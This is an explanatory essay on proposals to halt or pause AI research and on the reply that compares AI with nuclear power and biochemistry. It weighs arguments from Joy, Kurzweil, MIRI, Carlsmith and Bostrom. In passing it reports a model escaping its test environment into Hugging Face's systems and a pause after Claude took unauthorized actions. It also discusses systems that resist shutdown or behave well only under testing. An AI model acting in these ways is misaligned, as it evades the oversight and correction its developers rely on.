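# Arguments for halting AI research, and the comparison with nuclear power and biochemistry used to reject them

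## The proposal to halt AI research and the reply that points to nuclear power and biochemistry

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build computer systems that can do work for which people use their intelligence, such as conversing, programming or proving theorems. For at least 25 years, some scientists and writers have argued that part or all of this research is too dangerous to continue. Opponents of a halt often reply that stopping is impossible, because people are curious and someone will always carry on. They also argue that stopping is unnecessary, because humanity managed the dangers of nuclear technology and biochemistry without giving up either.

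Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers have no dependable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and people might be unable to correct a superintelligent system with the wrong aims. Meanwhile, a handful of companies are competing to build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* likens the concern to early discussions about atomic energy. Both sides therefore use the nuclear comparison, and much of the dispute is about what it proves.

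### What would stop, for how long, and for whom

A halt is a stop to AI research, or to a defined part of it, whether temporary or permanent. A moratorium is a halt that lasts until a stated date or until stated conditions hold. A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date. Relinquishment means giving up a technology or line of research because one judges it too dangerous, whether or not a law requires it. The computer scientist Bill Joy introduced the term to this debate in 2000.

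People who favour a halt may want to stop different things. The broadest halt would end all AI research, including work on programs that analyse X-rays or plan delivery routes. A narrower halt would cover only large training runs, the long computations that turn data into a frontier model. An even narrower one would cover only work that leads to superintelligence, though it is unclear how anyone could identify that work in advance. A halt on deployment would let research continue but keep new models from the public. This would help against misuse by customers but do little about a model that is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

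The best-known proposal is an open letter of March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, had signed it when Kahn (2023) reported on it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants a lasting global moratorium. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) distinguishes this from a short pause, which would buy time for the moratorium. The moratorium would give researchers time to understand AI well enough to solve its safety problems with confidence. Many activities could probably continue throughout, such as using narrow AI on biological and medical problems.

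In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a much smaller halt, which the company undertook alone. It had put off pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes two reasons, tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment. Amodei considered even six weeks a large concession in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had called for a slowdown in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Delaying one training run by about six weeks counts as a halt, though hardly the kind that the critics of halts have in mind. The industry calls this "pacing".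 *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some training and some releases, but that neither was stopping.

The companies also differ over who should decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, while OpenAI held that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules.

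An objection to one kind of halt may not apply to another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 letter. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, gave three reasons: "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion, those who paused might fall far behind those who did not, and AI promised great benefits in medicine, education and energy. The worry about falling behind applies when some developers ignore a halt. If a halt binds everyone, nobody falls behind, and the difficulty becomes verification, the means by which the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. The point about medicine weighs heavily against a halt to all AI research and less against MIRI's moratorium. It still has some weight against the moratorium, because a general system might find treatments that narrow ones miss, and the delay would then harm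 patients. The vague criterion could be replaced with a measurable one, such as a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though such a limit might not track danger.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

The argument took roughly its present form in 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that people should fear three fields: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He included machines with human-level intelligence under robotics, and expected computers to be powerful enough for them by about 2030.

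His argument starts with self-replication. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered organism, a molecular machine or an intelligent robot might make copies of itself, and the copies might make more. The harm from a single accident could therefore keep growing without further human help.

Joy then argued that individuals and small groups would be able to cause such an accident, or the same harm on purpose, when previously only states could. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. The new technologies would require only knowledge, without big facilities or scarce ingredients. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that governments had developed the old technologies in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new ones for profit, and nobody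 made money by publicising the dangers.

Joy argued that defences would be as dangerous as the threat. His main example was a proposal by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler for an immune system for the biosphere, made up of tiny machines that would hunt down harmful replicators. Joy objected that such a system might malfunction, as immune systems do, and attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He also considered an escape into space, but doubted that people would leave their troubles behind. The one realistic course he saw was to limit development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, though he knew that this went against a very old human desire to know.

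Joy saw a precedent for relinquishment in the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the country reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that pioneers them arms its future enemies. He recognized that relinquishment would be much harder to verify in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. In 1945, nuclear technology divided fairly well into commercial and military uses, and instruments could detect radioactivity. The three newer fields had no such division. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to commercial laboratories and networks, and Joy expected people to resist the resulting loss of privacy and trade secrets.

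Parts of the essay have held up better than others. Joy thought self-assembling molecular machinery was quite likely within twenty years, but it didn't arrive in that time. His date for AI looks much better. The claim that knowledge alone suffices only partly fits present AI, since training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips. But once a company has trained a model, copying the weights costs almost nothing. Joy saw the same pattern in biological weapons, which are expensive to develop but cheap to copy.

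### The replies

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) said that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies infeasible, but he disagreed with Joy's remedy.

Kurzweil answered that the broad fields could not and should not be given up. In his account, nanotechnology is the result of a general trend toward smaller devices, advanced by many groups with different aims, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He argued that competition makes abandoning such fields "economic suicide" for a person, a company or a nation. If governments tried anyway, the work would go underground, and only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He also pointed out that biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and asked whether anyone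 would tell cancer patients that research on their treatment was over because somebody might misuse the same tools.

Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up only the most dangerous parts of a field and continuing the rest. His examples came from nanotechnology. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline that researchers forgo devices that can replicate in a natural environment. Another rule would bar replicating devices from carrying their own instructions, so that each would have to fetch them from a secure central server. Kurzweil also proposed regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance. He thought that he and Joy really differed over how fine-grained relinquishment should be, which makes their famous quarrel narrower than a choice between stopping and not stopping.

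Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. Many people had feared the worst from these self-replicating programs, he argued, but the damage came to less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anybody, and replied that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. He may be right, but the comparison is still weak because defenders against computer viruses have been able to lose many times and learn from each loss, while Joy feared an accident that would leave nobody to learn from it.

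The philosopher Max More had answered Joy some months earlier, and more harshly, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits. More argued that relinquishment cannot work and that it is unethical.

More used the example of nuclear weapons to argue that relinquishment cannot work. These weapons spread even though they are terrifying enough to give everyone a reason to stop them and are relatively easy to detect. Technologies that promise cures and wealth, and that small groups can develop in secret, should be even harder to suppress. Since less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment, More concluded that open societies should speed up so that they have the best defences when somebody else's creation goes wrong.

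This is a good argument, but "spread" is a matter of degree. The effort failed if its aim was to stop any second country from ever getting the bomb. If the aim was to keep the number of countries small and to delay or prevent the rest from getting it, success depends on how many got it and when. Slowing the spread of a dangerous technology could be very valuable to people who want time to work on alignment, but of little value to those who think even one superintelligent system anywhere is too many.

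The ethical part depends heavily on the practical part. More put the chance of a successful global relinquishment at practically zero, and reasoned that a partial one would disarm responsible people and leave power with the resentful and the authoritarian, while billions of people went on suffering from diseases that the abandoned technologies might have cured. One of his arguments does not depend on whether relinquishment is practical. He wrote that even if it improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for those who value the free search for knowledge and human progress above mere survival. This is a disagreement about values, as More acknowledged, so facts about treaties or inspections could not settle it.

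A third reply went after an assumption that Joy shared with some of his critics. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected to the habit of reading the future off the technology alone. As late as 1974, they recalled, experts had forecast some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, and the actual number was about 100. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and shoppers in Europe, India and the United States got in the way. Brown and Duguid meant this as comfort for people whom Joy had frightened: society has brakes, and Joy had overlooked them. But it tells at least as strongly against inevitability as Kurzweil and More used it. If public opposition can slow a profitable technology, then "someone will always do it" is a forecast that can fail. (Their own forecasts were not immune. They thought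 computers almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, which language models have since disproved.)

### Which nuclear technology, and which biochemistry?

People who cite biochemistry as a dangerous science that went ahead usually mean genetic engineering or work on disease-causing microbes and viruses, rather than the chemistry of living things in general. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, is more exact than most. Under the heading that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology, he compares it with atomic energy and with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. By his account, scientists connected with a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, adopted a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, wrote safety guidelines and recommended that the research continue. He judges that the measures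 worked.

Biochemistry is an odd precedent to cite against halting research, because it includes a moratorium that Eden himself says everyone observed. A few pages later, he writes that a ban on AI research of the sort Joy wanted would probably drive programmers and private laboratories into unmonitored work. Both statements can be true, since a moratorium on a few experiments restricts researchers much less than a ban on a field. But then the argument depends much more on the size of the halt than on the similarity between AI and biochemistry.

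"Nuclear" also covers two different precedents. Governments build nuclear weapons in secret for use in war, and the history of these weapons bears on whether rival states can restrain themselves. Nuclear power is a civilian industry with paying customers, a risk of accidents and a record of public opposition, so it bears on whether a society will give up something useful out of fear. The two are linked because much of the underlying technology is dual use. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors, for example, can also enrich it for bombs. The main nuclear treaty rests on the distinction between weapons and power. A talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes the treaty roughly as a bargain in which most countries do without nuclear weapons and receive access to nuclear power in return.

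The speaker in that talk cites this treaty in support of a halt, together with the conventions against biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer. The speaker claims only that they show states have done similar things to some extent, and warns against concluding that a treaty on superintelligence would be routine. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic also pointed to nuclear arms control, citing agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown. Those agreements limited existing weapons and did not stop physicists from doing research.

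### The reply by analogy, premise by premise

The reply by analogy is the argument that AI research should not, or cannot, be halted because nuclear and biochemical research were not. It usually arrives in a sentence or two, with most of its parts unstated. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Nuclear technology and biochemistry were about as dangerous as AI is.
2. People did not halt research in those fields. They managed the dangers while the work went on.
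3. That was the right course, or the only one open to them.
4. AI resembles those fields in the respects that made it right, or unavoidable.

Therefore, the conclusion runs, a halt to AI research would be wrong, or would fail.

The reply assumes that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear power and biochemistry. It is meant for people who concede that AI is seriously dangerous, since anyone who thinks AI harmless already sees no reason for a halt. But the people it addresses may think AI more dangerous than any earlier technology. A superintelligent system might form plans and might resist correction, unlike a reactor or a virus, so people who fear that outcome will deny that success with reactors is much evidence about AI. The statement from the Center for AI Safety put AI in the same class of priority as nuclear war and pandemics, but it did not claim that the risks are equal in size or alike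 in kind.

The claim that people "did not halt research" is true of nuclear physics and biology as whole fields, but false of at least some dangerous work within them. The United States stopped developing biological weapons, and on Eden's account biologists suspended certain experiments. The survival of whole fields counts only against halting all AI research, so it does not answer the 2023 letter or MIRI's moratorium, both of which are narrower.

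The claim that it was right to continue nuclear and biochemical research rests largely on the fact that no worldwide catastrophe followed. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war had been 1 percent each year, independent of other years. Most people would call a policy with that risk reckless, yet the chance of getting through eighty years without such a war would be about 45 percent (0.99 to the 80th power). The record is evidence against much higher yearly risks, since at 5 percent the chance of avoiding war for eighty years falls below 2 percent. But distinguishing good management from moderate luck requires details such as near misses, accidents and what the safeguards caught.

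For the argument to work, AI needs to resemble an earlier technology only in whatever produced the earlier result. If inspectors could control the bomb because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, then it matters whether AI has an equally scarce ingredient. Biologists may have been able to pause some experiments because they were few and knew one another, in which case it matters how many laboratories train frontier models and how much they trust each other.

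### "Cannot" and "should not"

The word "or" in the third and fourth premises obscures the difference between two arguments that need different evidence. The claim that a halt cannot be done is about behaviour, so the evidence for or against it is the record of past attempts, including who agreed, who cheated, how soon anyone noticed, and what people lost by holding out. A single clear counterexample refutes the absolute claim that people never give up a powerful line of research. It only weakens the more careful claim that a halt to AI research would probably not last, and how much it does so depends on how closely the case matches AI.

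The claim that AI research should not be halted depends on how likely and how large the harm would be, the value of what people would lose by waiting, and how well the alternatives to a halt would reduce the danger. Whether a halt is feasible is a separate question.

Kurzweil, More and Eden all argue that a failed halt is worse than no halt, because it leaves the field to the people least willing to obey. If so, evidence that a halt would fail is also a reason not to try one. But their claim needs its own evidence, because a halt that some people evade might drive the work into hidden laboratories, or it might slow the work everywhere by depriving it of money, staff and large computers.

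It is hard to base both arguments on the same precedent. More's argument depends on the control of nuclear weapons having failed, since he claims that even a detectable and terrifying technology escaped control. But that control must have succeeded if humanity managed nuclear technology and can manage AI in the same way. And if nobody could have stopped nuclear research, then continuing it was not a decision, and its outcome is poor evidence that anyone decided wisely.

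## Why some people want AI research stopped

Most people who want AI research stopped argue that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to align them. If a superintelligent system had the wrong aims, people might never regain control of it, so the failure could be permanent. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault, which works only if somebody survives the failure and can still fix it. They conclude that research should stop, or slow down a great deal, until safety work has caught up. In 2000, Joy made much the same argument about self-replicating machines.

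The argument for stopping AI research does not depend on a catastrophe being likely, so people can accept it whether they put the chance at 10 percent or 95 percent. But people with such different estimates will disagree about how long to stop and how much to give up to do so.

### From a six-month pause to a worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. The two make the most sweeping demand, a global ban on frontier AI, the large computing facilities behind it and research into better algorithms. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight top-end AI chips without supervision.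 In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they accept that some governments might refuse to join, and they call for monitoring and strict enforcement. They do not reject superintelligence forever, but would use the halt to raise human intelligence, perhaps by genetic engineering, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

The signers of the March 2023 letter asked for far less. They wanted the laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause, but the laboratories carried on training.

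In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, published a one-sentence statement that tens of thousands of people later signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would end once both conditions were met, which makes it a moratorium. It would not apply to other AI research, and the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree.

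Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement against it (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026). Researchers at MIRI have already drafted a treaty for this. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build superintelligence. Miotti lists Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen among those who called for a ban, and these names cover most of the American political spectrum.

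Some legislators agree. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that by mid-September more than 70 British MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to back a bill from one of their number, Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

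According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think that people can postpone it but cannot prevent it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, makes a more qualified case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He wants governments and companies to develop "capability restraint" now, meaning the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires it, so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse. Within one country, he would make it illegal for an AI company to take a dangerous step until a neutral third party had certified that the step met clear safety standards, much as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear plants. Developers could continue each time they met the standards, unlike under the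 single, very long stop that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. Carlsmith is less hopeful about agreements between countries. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

### Is capability outrunning control?

Miotti first argues that engineers grow a frontier model from huge amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and then cannot read most of what is inside. He quotes Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps three percent of what happens in an AI model. Meanwhile, the models are getting stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, said that it had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours.

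*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) adds two items from August. OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that made such assessments. Bilge chose these examples as a campaigner, writing for ControlAI, but the facts come from OpenAI and the Financial Times.

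The argument depends on two claims, that a model is very capable and that its developers could lose control of it. Skill at hacking supports only the first, because a very capable model could still do exactly what its developers want. People who know the technology well disagree widely about whether developers can keep control of such a model.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Soares writes that "at least a 10% chance" of extinction from a rush to superintelligence is now a mainstream view among AI researchers. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40 percent in a comment that Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. These numbers are personal judgments about an event with no precedent rather than measurements, but they show that many people close to the work are frightened.

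Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the fear is badly overstated. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti published in Persuasion, he argues that intelligence is a loose collection of skills, so "smarter than humans" means little. He adds that self-improving programs are nothing new and that every process of improvement eventually reaches a limit. His main argument is that computers have no goals apart from their instructions.

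The computer scientist Stuart Russell had answered two of these points years earlier in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He concedes that intelligence has many dimensions, but notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people and that this has not given them power over people. He also denies that the danger depends on a machine inventing its own goals. A machine with almost any objective has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it do what people told it to do. Self-improvement surely has limits, but the argument requires only that they lie well above human ability.

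An incident in 2026 bears directly on whether developers can control their models. An OpenAI model broke out of its supposedly secure test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan points out that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced attacks, and that the model finished its task and reported back. He takes this as proof that AI has no will of its own. But the incident also fits Russell's account at least as well, because the model pursued an assigned goal by means that nobody had authorised. It is weaker evidence for a catastrophe, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and both companies fixed the flaws.

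Others accept that AI can be dangerous but see no need for special measures. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) argues that existing law, with some changes, can deal with the threats, and that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or defence. This approach is sensible for a faulty medical program, but it offers much less protection against a general system that its developers cannot control, and lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after the damage is done.

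Kaplan also objects that nobody can define what Miotti wants to ban. He argues that no test separates research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not, so a ban would have to cover all frontier models. He may well be right. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept such a ban, while the signers of the 2025 statement presumably hoped for a narrower one.

### Why trial and error might not be available

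Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs in response. People who want a halt say superintelligence could not be made safe this way, because the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct the design.

Russell thinks the common reply, that people could switch the system off, is about as realistic as beating a champion Go program by putting stones on the right squares. The system would have foreseen the attempt and taken precautions, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. His argument is convincing for a system that plans better than its operators in every relevant way. It applies less to the models that precede such a system, whose mistakes people can still catch.

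The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. If they do, researchers can make their mistakes early, while the harm is small, and incidents like the one at Hugging Face help them make later systems safer. If a much more capable system behaves differently, or recognises tests and behaves well during them, a disaster could follow many good results.

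The philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled safety testing mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumed that a system's chance of failing any given safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time. Repeated tests then help a decision-maker launch sooner when a system looks safe and wait when it looks dangerous. They are good at exposing very dangerous systems but usually do not show whether a risk is 10 or 20 percent. The model also assumes that the system does not behave differently because someone is watching.

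Carlsmith complains that many opponents of restraint never address this part of the argument. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, he writes, then their plan for those scenarios "is to die". This oversimplifies a little because, as he acknowledges, slowing down could itself cause a disaster in other scenarios. But it does show that opponents need to compare the downsides of a halt with the downsides of going ahead.

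### What waiting costs

A simple formula shows what the comparison depends on. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, and q the chance if they build it after a delay of T years. Let c be the yearly cost of delay, as a share of everything people stand to gain. Waiting is better if

(1 − q)(1 − cT) > 1 − p.

The right side is the chance that things go well without a delay. The left side is the chance that they go well after a delay, multiplied by the share of the benefits that remains.

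Suppose that a five-year delay would lower the risk from 10 percent to 7 percent. If each year of delay loses 0.3 percent of the benefits, the expected value of waiting is 0.93 × 0.985, or 0.916, compared with 0.900 for building now, so waiting is better. If each year loses 0.73 percent, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.896, and building now is better. The two options are equal when each year loses about 0.65 percent.

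Roughly 0.73 percent of the world's people die each year. Using that figure for c means assuming that a successful superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, which is a very large assumption, and counting only the lives of people who already exist. The formula itself assumes that everyone stops, that safety research continues during the halt and accounts for the difference between p and q, and that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value.

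The table gives the score for a five-year delay with different starting risks and yearly costs. In each row the delay removes 30 percent of the risk.

| Risk now → after five years | Build now | Wait, c = 0.1% | Wait, c = 0.3% | Wait, c = 0.73% | Wait, c = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 0.7% | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.869 |
| 10% → 7% | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.814 |
| 40% → 28% | 0.600 | 0.716 | 0.709 | 0.694 | 0.630 |

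Waiting is the worse choice at every cost shown if the starting risk is 1 percent, and the better one at every cost shown if it is 40 percent. If the starting risk is 10 percent, a small change in the estimates can reverse the result. At a yearly cost of 0.73 percent, waiting is worse if the delay brings the risk down to 7 percent, but better if it brings the risk down to 6.5 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to within half a percentage point, so people who start from a 10 percent risk cannot use the formula to decide whether to wait.

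Bostrom makes the most careful argument that delay is harmful. He compares AI development to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build superintelligence now or never, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

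This startling result comes mostly from the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same reasoning would allow a risk of one in three, which is still far more than most people would accept. Few people who want a halt propose a permanent one anyway.

When Bostrom lets people choose the date, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. At the rate of progress in the worked example, where the risk falls from 10 to 7 percent in five years, Bostrom's formula gives no delay for any starting risk below about 25 percent and a delay of nearly ten years for a starting risk of 50 percent. In most of the settings he tries, the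 best delay is less than ten years. It is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year, which is one divided by 40 years of remaining life. Carlsmith divides actual deaths by population and gets 0.75 percent. Carlsmith's number is better for a delay of a few years, because most people alive today are young enough to live through it. Bostrom's number would become more realistic over several decades as the present population grew old.

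Carlsmith also adds an estimated 0.1 percent chance per year that some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation during the wait. On his figures, a further year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He expects safety research to achieve that reduction each year for years, though maybe not for decades. He also criticises some on his own side, who sometimes talk as if a halt would be worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before research resumes, without considering what is lost with each extra year of delay.

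The two men differ most on whose interests count. Bostrom's paper deliberately considers only people who exist now, and he writes that it does not by itself support any policy. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations. For someone who does, a few years' delay hardly matters next to the loss of the entire future, and each year of delay does little harm beyond the 0.1 percent risk of another disaster. Bostrom himself argued similarly in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best for someone who counts all possible future people. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about a halt. Bostrom notes that interests also differ among the living, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

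The benefits may also be smaller than Bostrom supposes. Fukuyama, a political scientist, doubts in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that superintelligence would produce explosive economic growth, because growth needs many inputs besides intelligence. He was not arguing for a halt, but if he is right, a halt would delay smaller benefits. If success would prevent only half of all deaths, c falls to about 0.37 percent and waiting becomes the better choice in the worked example. Slow clinical trials would not have the same effect, because even if every cure reached patients ten years after superintelligence, a five-year halt would still delay each cure by five years.

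Kaplan argues from nearer-term benefits. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to reduce the toll by 80 to 90 percent. The same AI that could design a virus could also help design a vaccine against it. Like Kurzweil's point about medicine, this argument counts mainly against a halt to all AI, since self-driving cars do not require AI that is smarter than humans. Russell adds that the benefits depend on safety, noting that nuclear accidents greatly reduced the benefits people got from nuclear power.

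### Whether a halt would make AI safer

All these calculations assume that researchers would use the time well. Many alignment researchers doubt that they can learn much about superintelligence by studying weaker systems. If they are right, a halt might stop safety research too. Bostrom builds this into his later models. He expects moderate progress on safety until an advanced system exists, then a "safety windfall" once researchers can study it, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the capability exists and pausing briefly before wide deployment.

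Waiting for that moment works only if somebody is able to stop when it comes. Bostrom would prefer a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he observes that leads are now a few months at most. The system that offers the windfall is also the one that people fear. Miotti adds that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make dangerous projects too small to detect within a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026), a workshop paper on MIRI's technical governance site, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. If these arguments are right, waiting for the ideal moment could mean losing the chance to stop at all. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) therefore urges governments to act before another warning shot.

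Carlsmith would let alignment research on real models continue during a halt, since stopping it would waste much of the extra time. He would include research done by AI systems, because human researchers are few and slow. But exemptions make the rules harder to write and to check, and alignment research can also reveal how to build stronger models. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by giving up on alignment research by people of present-day intelligence and leaving it to people with enhanced brains. Carlsmith replies that enhancing people and waiting for them to do the research would probably take more than a decade, longer than he expects a halt to last.

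Another worry is that research might never restart. Investors could put their money elsewhere, skilled people could leave the field, and a temporary rule could become permanent by habit. Bostrom describes how this might happen unintentionally, because the people in charge may find it prudent to wait a little longer each time the restart date arrives. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but that a single international authority might postpone the restart indefinitely.

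In the worked example, with a yearly loss of 0.3 percent, a chance of only about 1.8 percent that the halt became permanent would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. This assumes that a world without superintelligence is worth no more than one where humanity is extinct, which is nearly true on Bostrom's figures because 40 years is little compared with 1,400. For anyone who thinks humanity could do well for a long time without superintelligence, a permanent halt would be a much smaller loss than extinction. Lost investment would be a smaller loss still if the money returned when the halt ended. A large, lasting withdrawal of money would also slow anyone who tried to continue in secret.

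Bostrom lists further ways a pause could backfire. An early pause with no visible result might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work might move into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability could jump suddenly when it ended, leaving society no time to adapt. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list doesn't show that a pause would probably backfire.

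Carlsmith's greatest concern about a halt is who would end up with power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, while several manufacturers compete. He sees no equally neutral body between rival countries, so a strict international halt might leave a single project, or a single dominant state, in control of advanced AI. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian governments. But unrestrained development could concentrate power too, and a delay might give societies time to prepare for that, so he does not claim to know whether restraint would raise or lower the risk overall. He still supports serious work on restraint, but accepts that it could someday do more harm than good even while a significant risk of misaligned AI remained.

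## Whether curiosity makes stopping impossible

Arguments for a halt hardly matter if nobody can stop, and many people think curiosity makes stopping impossible. They may mean that scientists cannot resist a fascinating problem, that someone will always carry on whatever most scientists do, or that people will eventually discover whatever there is to discover. These claims need different evidence. One scientist who abandons a fascinating problem disproves the first claim, but somebody else might still take over the work. Even if a discovery is certain to come eventually, researchers could still stop for ten years.

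### Can scientists resist?

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with "All men by nature desire to know." Joy quoted this in 2000 to admit how old and deep a value he was asking people to reconsider, not to show that stopping is impossible. He argued that common sense requires reconsidering it if the unlimited pursuit of knowledge could lead to extinction. Aristotle wrote only that people want to know, and people often don't do what they want. He also didn't single out any subject, so a person barred from one line of research would still have many other subjects to be curious about.

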